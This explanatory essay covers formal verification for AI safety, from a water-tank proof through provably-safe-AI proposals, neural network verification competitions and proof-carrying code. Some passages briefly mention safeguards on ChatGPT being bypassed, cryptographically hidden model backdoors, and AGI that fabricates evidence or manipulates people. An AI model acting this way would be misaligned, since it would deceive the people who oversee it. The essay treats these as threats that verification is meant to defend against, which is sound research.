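# Can AI systems be given formal safety guarantees, and how could demonstrations test this?

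## What is a formal safety guarantee, and who proposes one for AI?

Formal verification means proving, by logic that a machine can check, that a system as modelled meets a stated property in every case the model covers. The field arose in the 1980s. By 2000 chip designers routinely ran automatic provers on their circuits, and researchers have since built an operating-system kernel, seL4, with formal proofs of its properties. In 2023 and 2024 a group of computer scientists and physicists argued that society should ask developers of advanced AI for a mathematical guarantee that a system will not cause certain kinds of harm, instead of the test records they offer now. Other researchers doubt that proofs can cover the harms that matter most. Much of the disagreement is about what such a proof establishes, which a very small system can illustrate.

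### A tank and its proof

A controller fills a water tank and reads the water level at every time step. If the level is above 90 litres, it shuts the valve and no water enters. Otherwise it leaves the valve open, and at most 5 litres flow in before the next reading. The tank starts nearly empty, and its owner wants it never to hold more than 95 litres.

Suppose the programmer typed 92 where the design has 90. An engineer tests the controller by filling an empty tank at full flow. The level climbs through 5, 10 and 15 litres to 90 and then 95, where the valve shuts. The test passes, and it will pass no matter how often the engineer repeats it. If the tank had started with 2 litres, the level would have gone through 7 and 12 to 92, the valve would have stayed open, and the tank would have reached 97.

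A proof by induction shows that the controller as designed never lets the level exceed 95 litres. The level starts below 95. Assume that it is no higher than 95 at some step. If it is at or below 90, the valve is open and at most 5 litres enter, so the next level is no higher than 95. If it is above 90, the valve is shut and the level cannot rise, so the next level is again no higher than 95. The limit therefore holds at every step. The proof covers infinitely many runs, with any pattern of inflow within the limit, without anyone having to carry them out. If the program uses 92 instead of 90, the proof fails in the case the test missed, where the valve is open and 5 litres can raise the level from 92 to 97.

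Tests of AI systems miss cases too. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though experts had evaluated it in detail for several months. They add that somebody could use cryptography to hide a backdoor in a model so that testers would hardly ever find it without knowing the trigger.

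A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. For the tank, it is the requirement that the level never exceed 95 litres. The world model is the formal description of the environment used in the proof. Here it consists of the inflow limit, the fact that a shut valve lets nothing in, and the assumption that the reading equals the true level. A verifier is the procedure that establishes that the system meets its specification in the world model. A reader can do this by hand for the tank. For real software, people write proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, which are programs that check each step mechanically. A proof certificate is a record of the proof that a small trusted program can check, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it.

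If the level sensor sticks at 40 litres, the controller leaves the valve open at every step and the tank overflows. Every step of the proof was correct, but the proof assumed that the reading equals the level, which is no longer true. An engineer can weaken this assumption to let the reading be off by up to 2 litres either way. The valve may then stay open at a true level of 92 litres, and the same induction gives a limit of 97 litres instead of 95. But no such margin covers a sensor that has stopped responding.

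The mistyped 92 is an example of the implementation gap, the difference between what the specification requires and what the built system does, which a proof can close. The stuck sensor is an example of the world gap, where the specification and world model fail to match reality or what people intended. A controller that never opens the valve is another example, because it meets the tank's specification but leaves the owner without water. A proof alone cannot close the world gap, and critics such as Andrew Dickson have focused their objections on it.

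### Impossible or improbable

The proof about the tank is absolute, because the level cannot pass 95 litres within the model. Other guarantees limit the probability of failure. If the model might be wrong, even an absolute proof gives only a probabilistic guarantee about the real system. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

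If a tank controller runs once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and its sensor fails at most once in a million steps, the rule guarantees only about a 59 per cent chance that the tank gets through the year. With at most one failure in a billion steps, the chance rises to 99.95 per cent. The strength of the "proved" system therefore depends almost wholly on the sensor's failure rate, which somebody has to measure. Redundancy lowers the failure rate quickly, because two sensors that each fail at most once in a thousand steps, independently, fail together at most once in a million. But independence is itself an assumption about the world, and a frost that stops both sensors would invalidate the calculation.

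Testing alone can also give a bound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. This is somewhat generous, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average still has about a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without a failure. The conditions may also change, since human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

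### The 2023 proposal: nothing short of proof

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, made the strictest proposal. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a potential adversary. They expect it to surpass the best humans at hacking, planning and persuasion, and it may be malicious or serve a malicious person. They argue that evidence of safety would be weak against such an opponent, because it can fabricate evidence and manipulate the people who weigh it. They would rely on proof instead, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. In his December talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics should rule out the harm.

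They support the claim that only proof is sufficient with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so they reason that if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be a way to violate that property, and a powerful enough AGI may find it. This step is sound for a fully described machine, and it hardly needs Gödel's theorem, since somebody could in principle check every reachable state. In practice, 300 bits of memory already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof may therefore exist that nobody will ever find, so the lack of a known proof is weak evidence of a flaw. If the axioms describe the machine only in part, the absence of a proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation, perhaps in a different machine that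 also fits them. The argument is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not establish that every system without one will be compromised.

The proposal depends on checking a proof being far easier than finding one. A verifier for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can therefore write both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, while people control the specification and the short checker. A program that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro take from George Necula's 1998 thesis. They expect the deployed program to be ordinary code rather than a neural network, a view they call controversial. Networks are good at learning, they say, but once a network has discovered an algorithm, AI tools can extract it and rewrite it as code. In his talk, Tegmark presented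 a toy example in which his group trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its method as Python code, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the method is correct for all numbers.

Proved software is of little use if an attacker can run something else. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose provably compliant hardware, meaning chips and machines that check for a proof before they act and refuse anything that lacks one. The rules this hardware enforces are called "provable contracts", which extend the self-executing contracts of blockchains to physical devices. The tank's valve, for instance, would have a motor that ignores any command without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro take their example from an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make the DNA and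 spreads the virus by drone. Under provable contracts, the design software, the processors it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drone would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all of them. Sensors in the hardware would detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys.

They concede that some of these components do not exist, and the paper ends with a list of challenge problems. Several concern proof itself: automating verification, collecting a large database of verified programs, and extending the methods to programs that compute with probabilities. Others concern physical conditions of the kind the tank proof took for granted. These include sensors with quantifiable reliability, formal models of tamper detection, and chips open to inspection. Inspectable chips are a response to an attack in which a hidden capacitor, charged by a rare instruction, eventually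 opens a backdoor. The paper also proposes applications: AI that expires on a set date, AI that runs only in permitted places, and processors that stop unless a regulator keeps sending them digital tokens. In August 2024, proponents followed with a longer list of projects.

### The 2024 proposal: three components and a scale for each

Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with fifteen others. The paper groups their plan with several others into one family. A system belongs to the family if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier. A policy π chooses actions from past observations and actions. A world model *m* gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification φ assigns the pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that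 number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a range that society permits. For the tank, φ could be the lowest probability, over all possible inflows, that the level stays within 95 litres, which the induction shows is 1.

The world model gives a *set* of distributions because people often know what could happen without knowing how likely it is. The tank's inflow, for example, is known only to be at most 5 litres, so the proof has to hold for every value up to that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people the same way, listing the behaviours a person might show and requiring safety under each. They also ask that the model's simplifications err towards caution.

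For each component they grade the options by how much safety an approach would give if somebody made it work:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
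| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | Logic, with neural components for some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | AI-written parts that humans have audited | The same search, guided by internal states |
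| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with guided search |
| 8 | | | Known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

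World models at levels 0 and 5 can look alike because both levels include systems with no model of the outside world. A proof that a program sorts every list correctly is at level 5 because it doesn't need one, while a chatbot trained without one is at level 0 because its assumptions are left unstated. The grades also deserve some caution. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written models at level 4 or 5, but the tank's hand-written model left out sensor failure, even though the tank's proof earns a 10.

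The 2024 proposal accepts weaker guarantees than the 2023 one. A bound on the probability of harm is enough, and the definition even admits an estimate that becomes correct only as computing time grows without limit, although the paper says that strong guarantees need a verifier of level 8 or above. Tegmark had already moved some way towards this in his December talk, where he proposed outlawing AGI without provable safety bounds, or at least without quantitative ones, as the law does with untested drugs. The 2023 plan depends on world models derived from physics, but in the 2024 proposal these are one option among several. Tegmark and Omohundro's subtitle calls their approach "the only path to controllable AGI", whereas the later paper says that its approach "may be necessary" and recommends it as part of a portfolio that includes ordinary testing. The later paper also recommends monitoring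 for signs that the world model has failed, with a backup system to take over. In the tank, a reading that stays at 40 while water pours in would be such a sign.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader range of uses, from translating C programs into Rust, where the specification is roughly that both programs behave alike, to a "climate agent" that stabilises the climate without harming ecosystems. Nearly all the difficulty with the climate agent lies in the world model. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that the model can include the uncertainty, that every safety strategy relies on some beliefs about the world, and that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. The last reply seems to me the least convincing, because a guarantee needs a model good enough to exclude every harmful plan,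 while an attacker needs only one good enough for a single plan to succeed.

Dalrymple directs a publicly funded programme on one version of the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59m. The work ARIA funds includes proof certificates for neural controllers, which is the tank problem on a larger scale. In an interview of 28 November, ARIA (2025) explained that leading AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and widen its mathematical toolkit instead. ARIA's revised thesis describes open-source tools that fleets of AI agents use to produce formally verified artifacts.

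### The network, its outputs or the outcome

Suppose a neural network now controls the tank. An engineer could try to prove a property of the network itself, such as that it outputs "shut" for every reading above 90. The proof would need no model of the water or pipes, but it would have to work through the network's learned weights. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the insides of language models far too messy to verify easily.

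The engineer could instead leave the network unexamined and have a verifier check each command it issues or program it writes, letting through only what meets the specification. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, the guarantee then holds even if nobody understands the network. Programs suit this approach well because they are already precise enough to prove things about, and an AI that gets better at mathematics can supply more of the proofs.

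The tank's owner, however, cares whether water ends up on the floor. Guaranteeing that it won't requires a world model that accurately describes the actual valve, pipe and sensor for as long as the tank is in use. Better theorem provers would make such a guarantee easier to derive, but someone would still have to check whether the sensor works.

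## Can a trained neural network itself be proved safe?

Some people object in principle to the idea of proving a network safe, usually citing two theorems. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. "Never outputs instructions for a weapon" is such a property, so no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

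Turing supposed there was a procedure H that always correctly determines whether a program halts. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H outputs. If H outputs that D stops, D loops forever, and if H outputs that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

Both theorems apply only to a single procedure that must work for every program. They don't prevent anyone from proving a property of one particular program, as in the induction proof for the tank controller. They also allow a procedure that is right about every program it accepts and answers "don't know" about the rest. A developer can therefore design a system to make a proof easier, and decline to deploy it if they can't find one. Most practical programs are far from the difficult cases. Controlling a valve, for example, doesn't require searching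 for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether a program that stops only when it finds such a number would ever stop, because Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number, is unproven.

A trained network is an easier case than a general program. A typical network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each performing a fixed list of operations, so the computation always ends. A chatbot that reads a limited amount of text has finitely many possible inputs, and somebody could in principle check them all. The problem may become undecidable again if the network can run code with unlimited memory. For the network alone, the obstacle is the time a proof would take.

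### Two results from 2025

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) adapt Turing's argument to prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. The result depends heavily on how they define these words. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving any problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

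The proof constructs, for any system A, a program that runs A on the program's own text. If A answers that the program always stops, the program loops forever. If A gives any other answer, the program stops at once. If A is safe, it cannot answer that the program always stops, because that answer would be false. The program therefore stops, and a person who assumes that A is safe can prove this. A cannot give that answer, so it is not an AGI under the paper's definition.

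This does not refute the reply about design. The theorem assumes that a system is safe and shows that it must leave one contrived question unanswered, so the system does not count as AGI but is still safe. "Safe" here means only truthful, so a system that gave correct instructions for making a nerve agent would qualify. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their examples are worst cases, but add that programs that call an AI system may not be so implausible once such systems have general abilities. The result would matter most if people asked an AI to certify software that contains a copy of the same AI.

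They also prove a version for finite problems, which the point about finite networks does not rebut. For any time limit T, they construct a program that does not stop within T steps. The reason takes a few lines to explain, but a safe system has to run for almost T steps before it can report that the program does not stop within the limit.

Semantic self-verification is the problem of deciding whether a statement about its own meaning is true. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, considers a system that has to check its own reading of the rules it follows. The rules contain *n* ambiguous terms with two possible meanings each, and constraints exclude some combinations of meanings. In Young's proof, the statement to check is that at least one combination satisfies every constraint.

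Young's example has three principles. "Be helpful" can mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests. "Be honest" can mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "protect privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. A system that gives users what they request must record conversations, since good answers need the history. A system that corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests, since a correction may go against what they asked for. Five of the eight combinations of meanings satisfy both constraints.

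Young proves that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed combination quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The proof translates 3-SAT into this problem. The task in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is true. A typical clause is "*a* or not *b* or *c*".

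The number of combinations doubles with each ambiguous term, but 20 terms still give only about a million, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds. Young infers that a system that answers complex questions of this kind quickly cannot have checked its interpretation completely. That doesn't follow for any particular case, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can have many easy instances. People who write rules can also limit the number of ambiguous terms, which is the same reply as the one to Rice's theorem. A more serious difficulty is that the example has five different consistent readings, and consistency alone cannot show which one people intended. Young's shorter paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" is incomplete, and proposes physical limits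 that hold whatever the software does.

### How a verifier bounds a network

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual form of the problem. Someone chooses a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and the verifier must show that no input in the region produces an unsafe output. The region contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier calculates the range of values each layer can produce from the range it receives.

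Consider a network with one input *x*, two hidden units and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x* + 1) − ReLU(*x*).

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose *x* is a scaled reading between −1 and 1, *y* is how far the network opens the tank's valve, and an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.2.

The simplest method uses plain intervals. The first unit receives *x* + 1, which is between 0 and 2, so its output lies in [0, 2]. The second receives *x*, so its output lies in [0, 1]. The lower bound on the difference is 0 − 1 = −1 and the upper bound is 2 − 0 = 2, which gives [−1, 2]. This interval is correct but too loose for the engineer's proof. Its upper bound combines an output of 2 from the first unit with an output of 0 from the second, which never occur together because the first unit outputs 2 only when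 *x* = 1, and the second then outputs 1.

The verifier can split the region at 0, where ReLU(*x*) changes behaviour. For *x* between −1 and 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs *x* + 1, so *y* lies in [0, 1]. For *x* between 0 and 1, plain intervals give [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2], which is still too loose. If the verifier cuts this half into ten equal pieces, the upper bound falls to 1.1 and the engineer has a proof, though no number of pieces would lower the bound to exactly 1. Keeping *x* as a symbol gives (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1 immediately. The two halves together then give [0, 1], the true range.

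Computer scientists call this procedure branch and bound. Its weakness is that the number of cases can double with each unit whose input can be either positive or negative, so *k* such units can need 2ᵏ cases. Verifiers therefore try to tighten the bound before splitting. One way is to use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as sets of points reached by moving from a centre along several directions, by independent amounts between −1 and 1. When two quantities depend on the same amount, their shared part cancels when the verifier subtracts one from the other. In the example, a zonotope encloses ReLU(*x*) in the band between *x*/2 and *x*/2 + 1/2. Subtracting this band from *x* + 1 gives a range of [0, 1.5] for *y* without any split.

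Another method adjusts the slope of the line below the curve. ReLU(*x*) is never less than α*x* for any α between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most *x* + 1 − α*x*. The highest value of this bound is 2 with α = 0 and 1 with α = 1, and 1 is the true maximum. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes in every layer at once and splits only where the bounds remain too loose.

No known method is fast on every network. Young recounts that Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is hard because such networks can easily express 3-SAT. Each input, between 0 and 1, stands for a variable. For the clause "*a* or not *b* or *c*", the unit ReLU(1 − *a* − (1 − *b*) − *c*) outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The expression *a* − ReLU(2*a* − 1) is 0 only when *a* is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 excludes the values in between.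 A verifier that could always quickly decide whether all these outputs can be 0 at once could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Researchers have tested verifiers on such networks. One problem set in the 2026 verification competition consists of 100 random formulas in this form, each with up to 100 variables and so up to about 10³⁰ assignments. Four tools answered all 100 correctly within the time limit. NP-completeness therefore predicts poorly how a verifier will do on a particular network, and the competition's other results are more informative.

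### What verifiers can prove today

Research groups have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part on 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report eleven teams and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. A selection of its results shows the range of networks and properties:

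| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | Stability across a region of states | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Correct class for variants of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Constraints on turn advice across ranges of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 186 |
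| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label for slightly altered images | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | Same label for altered images | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label for slightly altered images | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label for altered images | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The ACAS Xu networks are the most encouraging case. They advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can express a safety requirement as ranges of inputs and outputs. When researchers first tried to check whether the networks met such requirements, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 of these problems, with less than two minutes allowed for each.

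Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels are a stop sign, so for image classifiers the competition uses local robustness instead, which means the network must give the same label to every image within a small distance of one particular image. For the vision transformers, the distance is 1/255 per colour value, a single step on the usual scale of brightness. The 18 proofs about VGGNet16 are impressive for a network of that size, but each covers only changes to a single image, in some cases to a single pixel of it. A change that looks small to a person, such as turning the picture slightly, can fall well outside what the proof covers.

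A network's size is also a poor predictor of the result. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, which are about a hundredth the size of VGGNet16. In most cases, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample, which showed that the property was false.

Developers can train networks to make proofs easier. Singh and Chawla, in *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, argue that formal methods can steer training towards safety properties as well as prove them afterwards. Results in the competition report suggest that training for provability reduces accuracy. One network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and a verifier can prove the label stable for 66 per cent at a distance of 2/255. For a network of the same design at 8/255, the figures drop to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Few companies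 would accept such a loss of accuracy in a product, though a controller with few inputs may not have the same problem.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Some problem sets include counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, which exposes tools that wrongly report a proof. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, even though Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak made it in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code to write the program. The competition does not yet require proof certificates, so "proved" in the table means that a large, complicated program reported success. Ladner and colleagues name certificates as a longer-term goal.

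### Transformers and language models

Modern language models are transformers, in which each part of the input draws on other parts through attention. The competition's transformers classify images, and the α,β-CROWN team made them very small so that verifiers might be able to verify them. They have two or three layers and label only about 60 per cent of images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, which somewhat understates its ability because the team had removed the images that a basic method could already verify. Another tool, ACT, received credit for all 200, but this set would not expose a verifier that wrongly reports proofs, because the team had also removed images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

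Text raises a different problem, which is how to specify the inputs that the proof covers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every one. A proof therefore needs a set of prompts with a compact description, such as all those that match a pattern.

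The same paper considers limiting how sharply the output may change when the input changes, but rejects the idea. Such limits become too pessimistic over many layers, and they would keep the model from concentrating its attention on a few tokens, which it must do to carry out precise procedures.

The sentence classifiers in the competition are the closest to a chatbot. One of their two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first converts the sentence into numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the result. The researchers generated misspellings and paraphrases of each sentence and took the smallest box that contains all their numerical forms. The verifier then had to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. In 662 of 1,080 cases, the network misclassified at least one point in the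 box, though some of these points may match no real sentence. A successful proof does not cover the language model, and a paraphrase that the researchers did not generate may lie outside the box.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A verifier of this kind treats the weights as numbers without any meaning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights what procedure it has learned. If they understood how a network solves its task, they might be able to prove more with less computation. Gross and colleagues tried this on one-layer, attention-only transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The model's task, Max-of-*K*, was to output the largest of *K* numbers, and the researchers aimed to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

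The most obvious way to prove a model's exact accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. But if each input is four numbers between 0 and 63, there are already 16.8 million inputs, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. If a researcher finds that the model pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it, the proof can compare attention between pairs of numbers and check that copying works for each number, without going through every combination.

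Gross and colleagues devised several proof strategies that use different amounts of such understanding. More understanding reduced the computation the proofs needed, and the tightness of the resulting bound measured how faithful the explanation was. Relying on an explanation loosens the bound, however, because an explanation never accounts for the weights completely, and a valid proof has to assume that the unexplained remainder does as much damage as possible. If 20 parts of a model each have an unexplained error of up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a total of 2, even though independent random errors of that size would typically add up to less than 0.5. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and identify them as a key obstacle. They also made little progress in shortening the part of the proof about what the model outputs once it attends to a number.

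Quinn Dougherty, who promotes formal methods for AI security, wrote in October 2025 that the paper was "approximately a negative result". Dougherty considered it the last real chance to formally verify neural networks in time to matter, and thought it showed that proofs about the best current transformers would take too much computation. Even for a toy task, the computation needed grew only slightly more slowly than the cube of the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. Increasing the width from 32 to the 768 of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would multiply the computation by nearly 14,000.

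That growth is less of a problem than it sounds, because multiplying two of the model's weight matrices also takes time proportional to the cube of the width. The accumulated errors are the stronger reason to agree with Dougherty, because more computing power can make a long proof feasible but can't improve a short proof whose bound has become useless. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, which would help with the errors but would no longer give a proof.

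*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds on attention in the first two of GPT-2's twelve layers. The bounds cover a small neighbourhood of each input, so a finding about which tokens a part of the model attends to also holds for nearby inputs. The test consisted of 480 queries from five samples, and each sample took about a second in the first layer. GPT-2 is a real language model with 124 million parameters, a considerable step up from Max-of-*K*. But errors have had the least opportunity to accumulate in the first layers, and a bound on attention there is still far from a bound on the text that the model produces.

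### Rounding errors and graphics processors

The calculations so far assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. From left to right, it first gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change between runs, so the same model can give slightly different results for the same input.

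Numerical precision is a problem even for the small networks in VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while the networks run with limited precision. A counterexample very close to the boundary of a property may therefore count as valid on one machine and invalid on another. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software versions and allowed an error of 0.0001 in the outputs. This made the results repeatable but did not settle whether borderline counterexamples are valid.

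The list of projects for provably safe AI that Goldhaber and Omohundro published in August 2024 included a library of machine-learning methods with provable bounds on their behaviour. In the discussion below the list, Zac Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would get useful bounds, because GPUs are nondeterministic and number formats vary, and offered to bet on it. Omohundro replied that a proof can use enclosures, which are ranges guaranteed to contain whatever the hardware computes. The proof can then show that the final range contains nothing unsafe, without having to predict the exact result. In the small sum above, the range from 1000 to 1010 contains the results of both orders of addition.

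Another participant objected that for a model such as Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters and 8-bit numbers, these ranges would become so wide that they excluded nothing. If each layer can at worst double the error, an error of one part in a billion can exceed 1 after 30 layers. Omohundro answered that the ranges are often wide because plain intervals ignore the connections between values. He expected advanced AI theorem provers to find accurate bounds.

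The objector accepted that better methods exist but pointed out that tracking every connection takes exponential time. The objector also believed that an adversary who controlled the order of the additions could steer a large model into dangerous behaviour. If so, the wide bound is correct, and no theorem prover can tighten it, because the statement the engineer wants to prove is false. The model would be safe only if rounding errors behave like random noise, an assumption the objector thought reasonable.

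This last argument is the hardest to answer, though nobody in the exchange measured how far an adversary could push a real model in this way. Omohundro is right that nondeterminism is no obstacle in principle. A developer could also fix the order of every addition so that a proof had to describe only one computation, though this would probably slow the model down. Neither point makes the bounds for a large transformer narrow enough to be useful, and there is no sign from the competition that current tools could do so. Omohundro conceded that trying to bound the behaviour of complex networks such as transformers may not be fruitful, and he prefers proofs about what the network produces.

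## Can an AI be made to prove that what it produces is safe?

The approach Omohundro prefers is proof-carrying code, in which the network must supply a proof with each program or control rule it writes.

The idea comes from operating systems. The kernel, the part with full control of the machine, has to protect itself against outside programs, but isolating them or checking them as they run slows them down. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) instead had the kernel publish a safety policy and run any program that came with a valid proof that it obeyed the policy.

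*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applies the method to a short routine that adds up a list of numbers. The policy states which memory addresses the routine may read, and one rule is that the address of a list is readable unless the list is empty. The supplier and the receiver each run the same procedure over the machine instructions to compute a logical formula. If the formula is true, the routine obeys the policy. Part of the formula requires the list to be non-empty whenever the routine reads its first item. The supplier can prove this because the code tests for an empty list beforehand. If an attacker deleted the test, the receiver would compute a different formula, and the proof would no longer match it. Any change that left the proof valid would also leave the routine safe, so the receiver doesn't need to trust the supplier.

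However, the policy covers only memory and types. A routine that returned 0 for every list would pass, because the policy requires only that the result be an integer.

### From specification to accepted proof

*VeriContest* (2026) is a set of about a thousand competitive-programming problems in the language Rust, with expert-validated specifications. In October 2026 a verification company, Asymptotic, had AI models prove that the set's programs meet their specifications. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows one program through the whole process, a program that reverses the digits of a number, so that 123 becomes 321.

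The program keeps two numbers, the digits still to move and the result so far. It repeatedly moves the last digit of the first to the end of the second, going from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Both are signed 32-bit integers, so neither can exceed 2,147,483,647, and the program must return 0 if the reversed number doesn't fit.

The specification defines the right answer with a function *h* on whole numbers of any size. If no digits of *x* remain, *h*(0, *a*) = *a*. Otherwise *h*(*x*, *a*) moves one digit from *x* to *a* and applies *h* again, or gives 0 if the new result is over the limit. The program is correct if it returns *h*(*x*, 0) for every input *x*, with the sign restored for negative numbers.

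Software translates the program and the specification into Lean and turns the requirement into a theorem, leaving a gap for the proof. Claude Opus 5.5 filled the gap with a proof that uses an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop. The invariant is that neither number is negative and that *h* applied to the pair still gives the final answer. In the example, *h*(123, 0), *h*(12, 3), *h*(1, 32) and *h*(0, 321) are all 321. When no digits remain, *h*(0, *a*) is *a*, so the program's result is correct. Lean accepted the model's third submission, about 150 lines long, after roughly two minutes of work.

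The model may write only the proof. Everything else in the file has to match the original byte for byte, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out "sorry", a Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof. Every accepted proof then has to pass again in a fresh copy of the project.

The theorem covers all 4.3 billion possible inputs and rules out overflow errors. But the specification repeats the program's steps, so someone who misunderstood the exercise could have made the same mistake in both. Requiring the output to contain the input's digits in reverse order would have been a more independent check.

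### What people still have to trust

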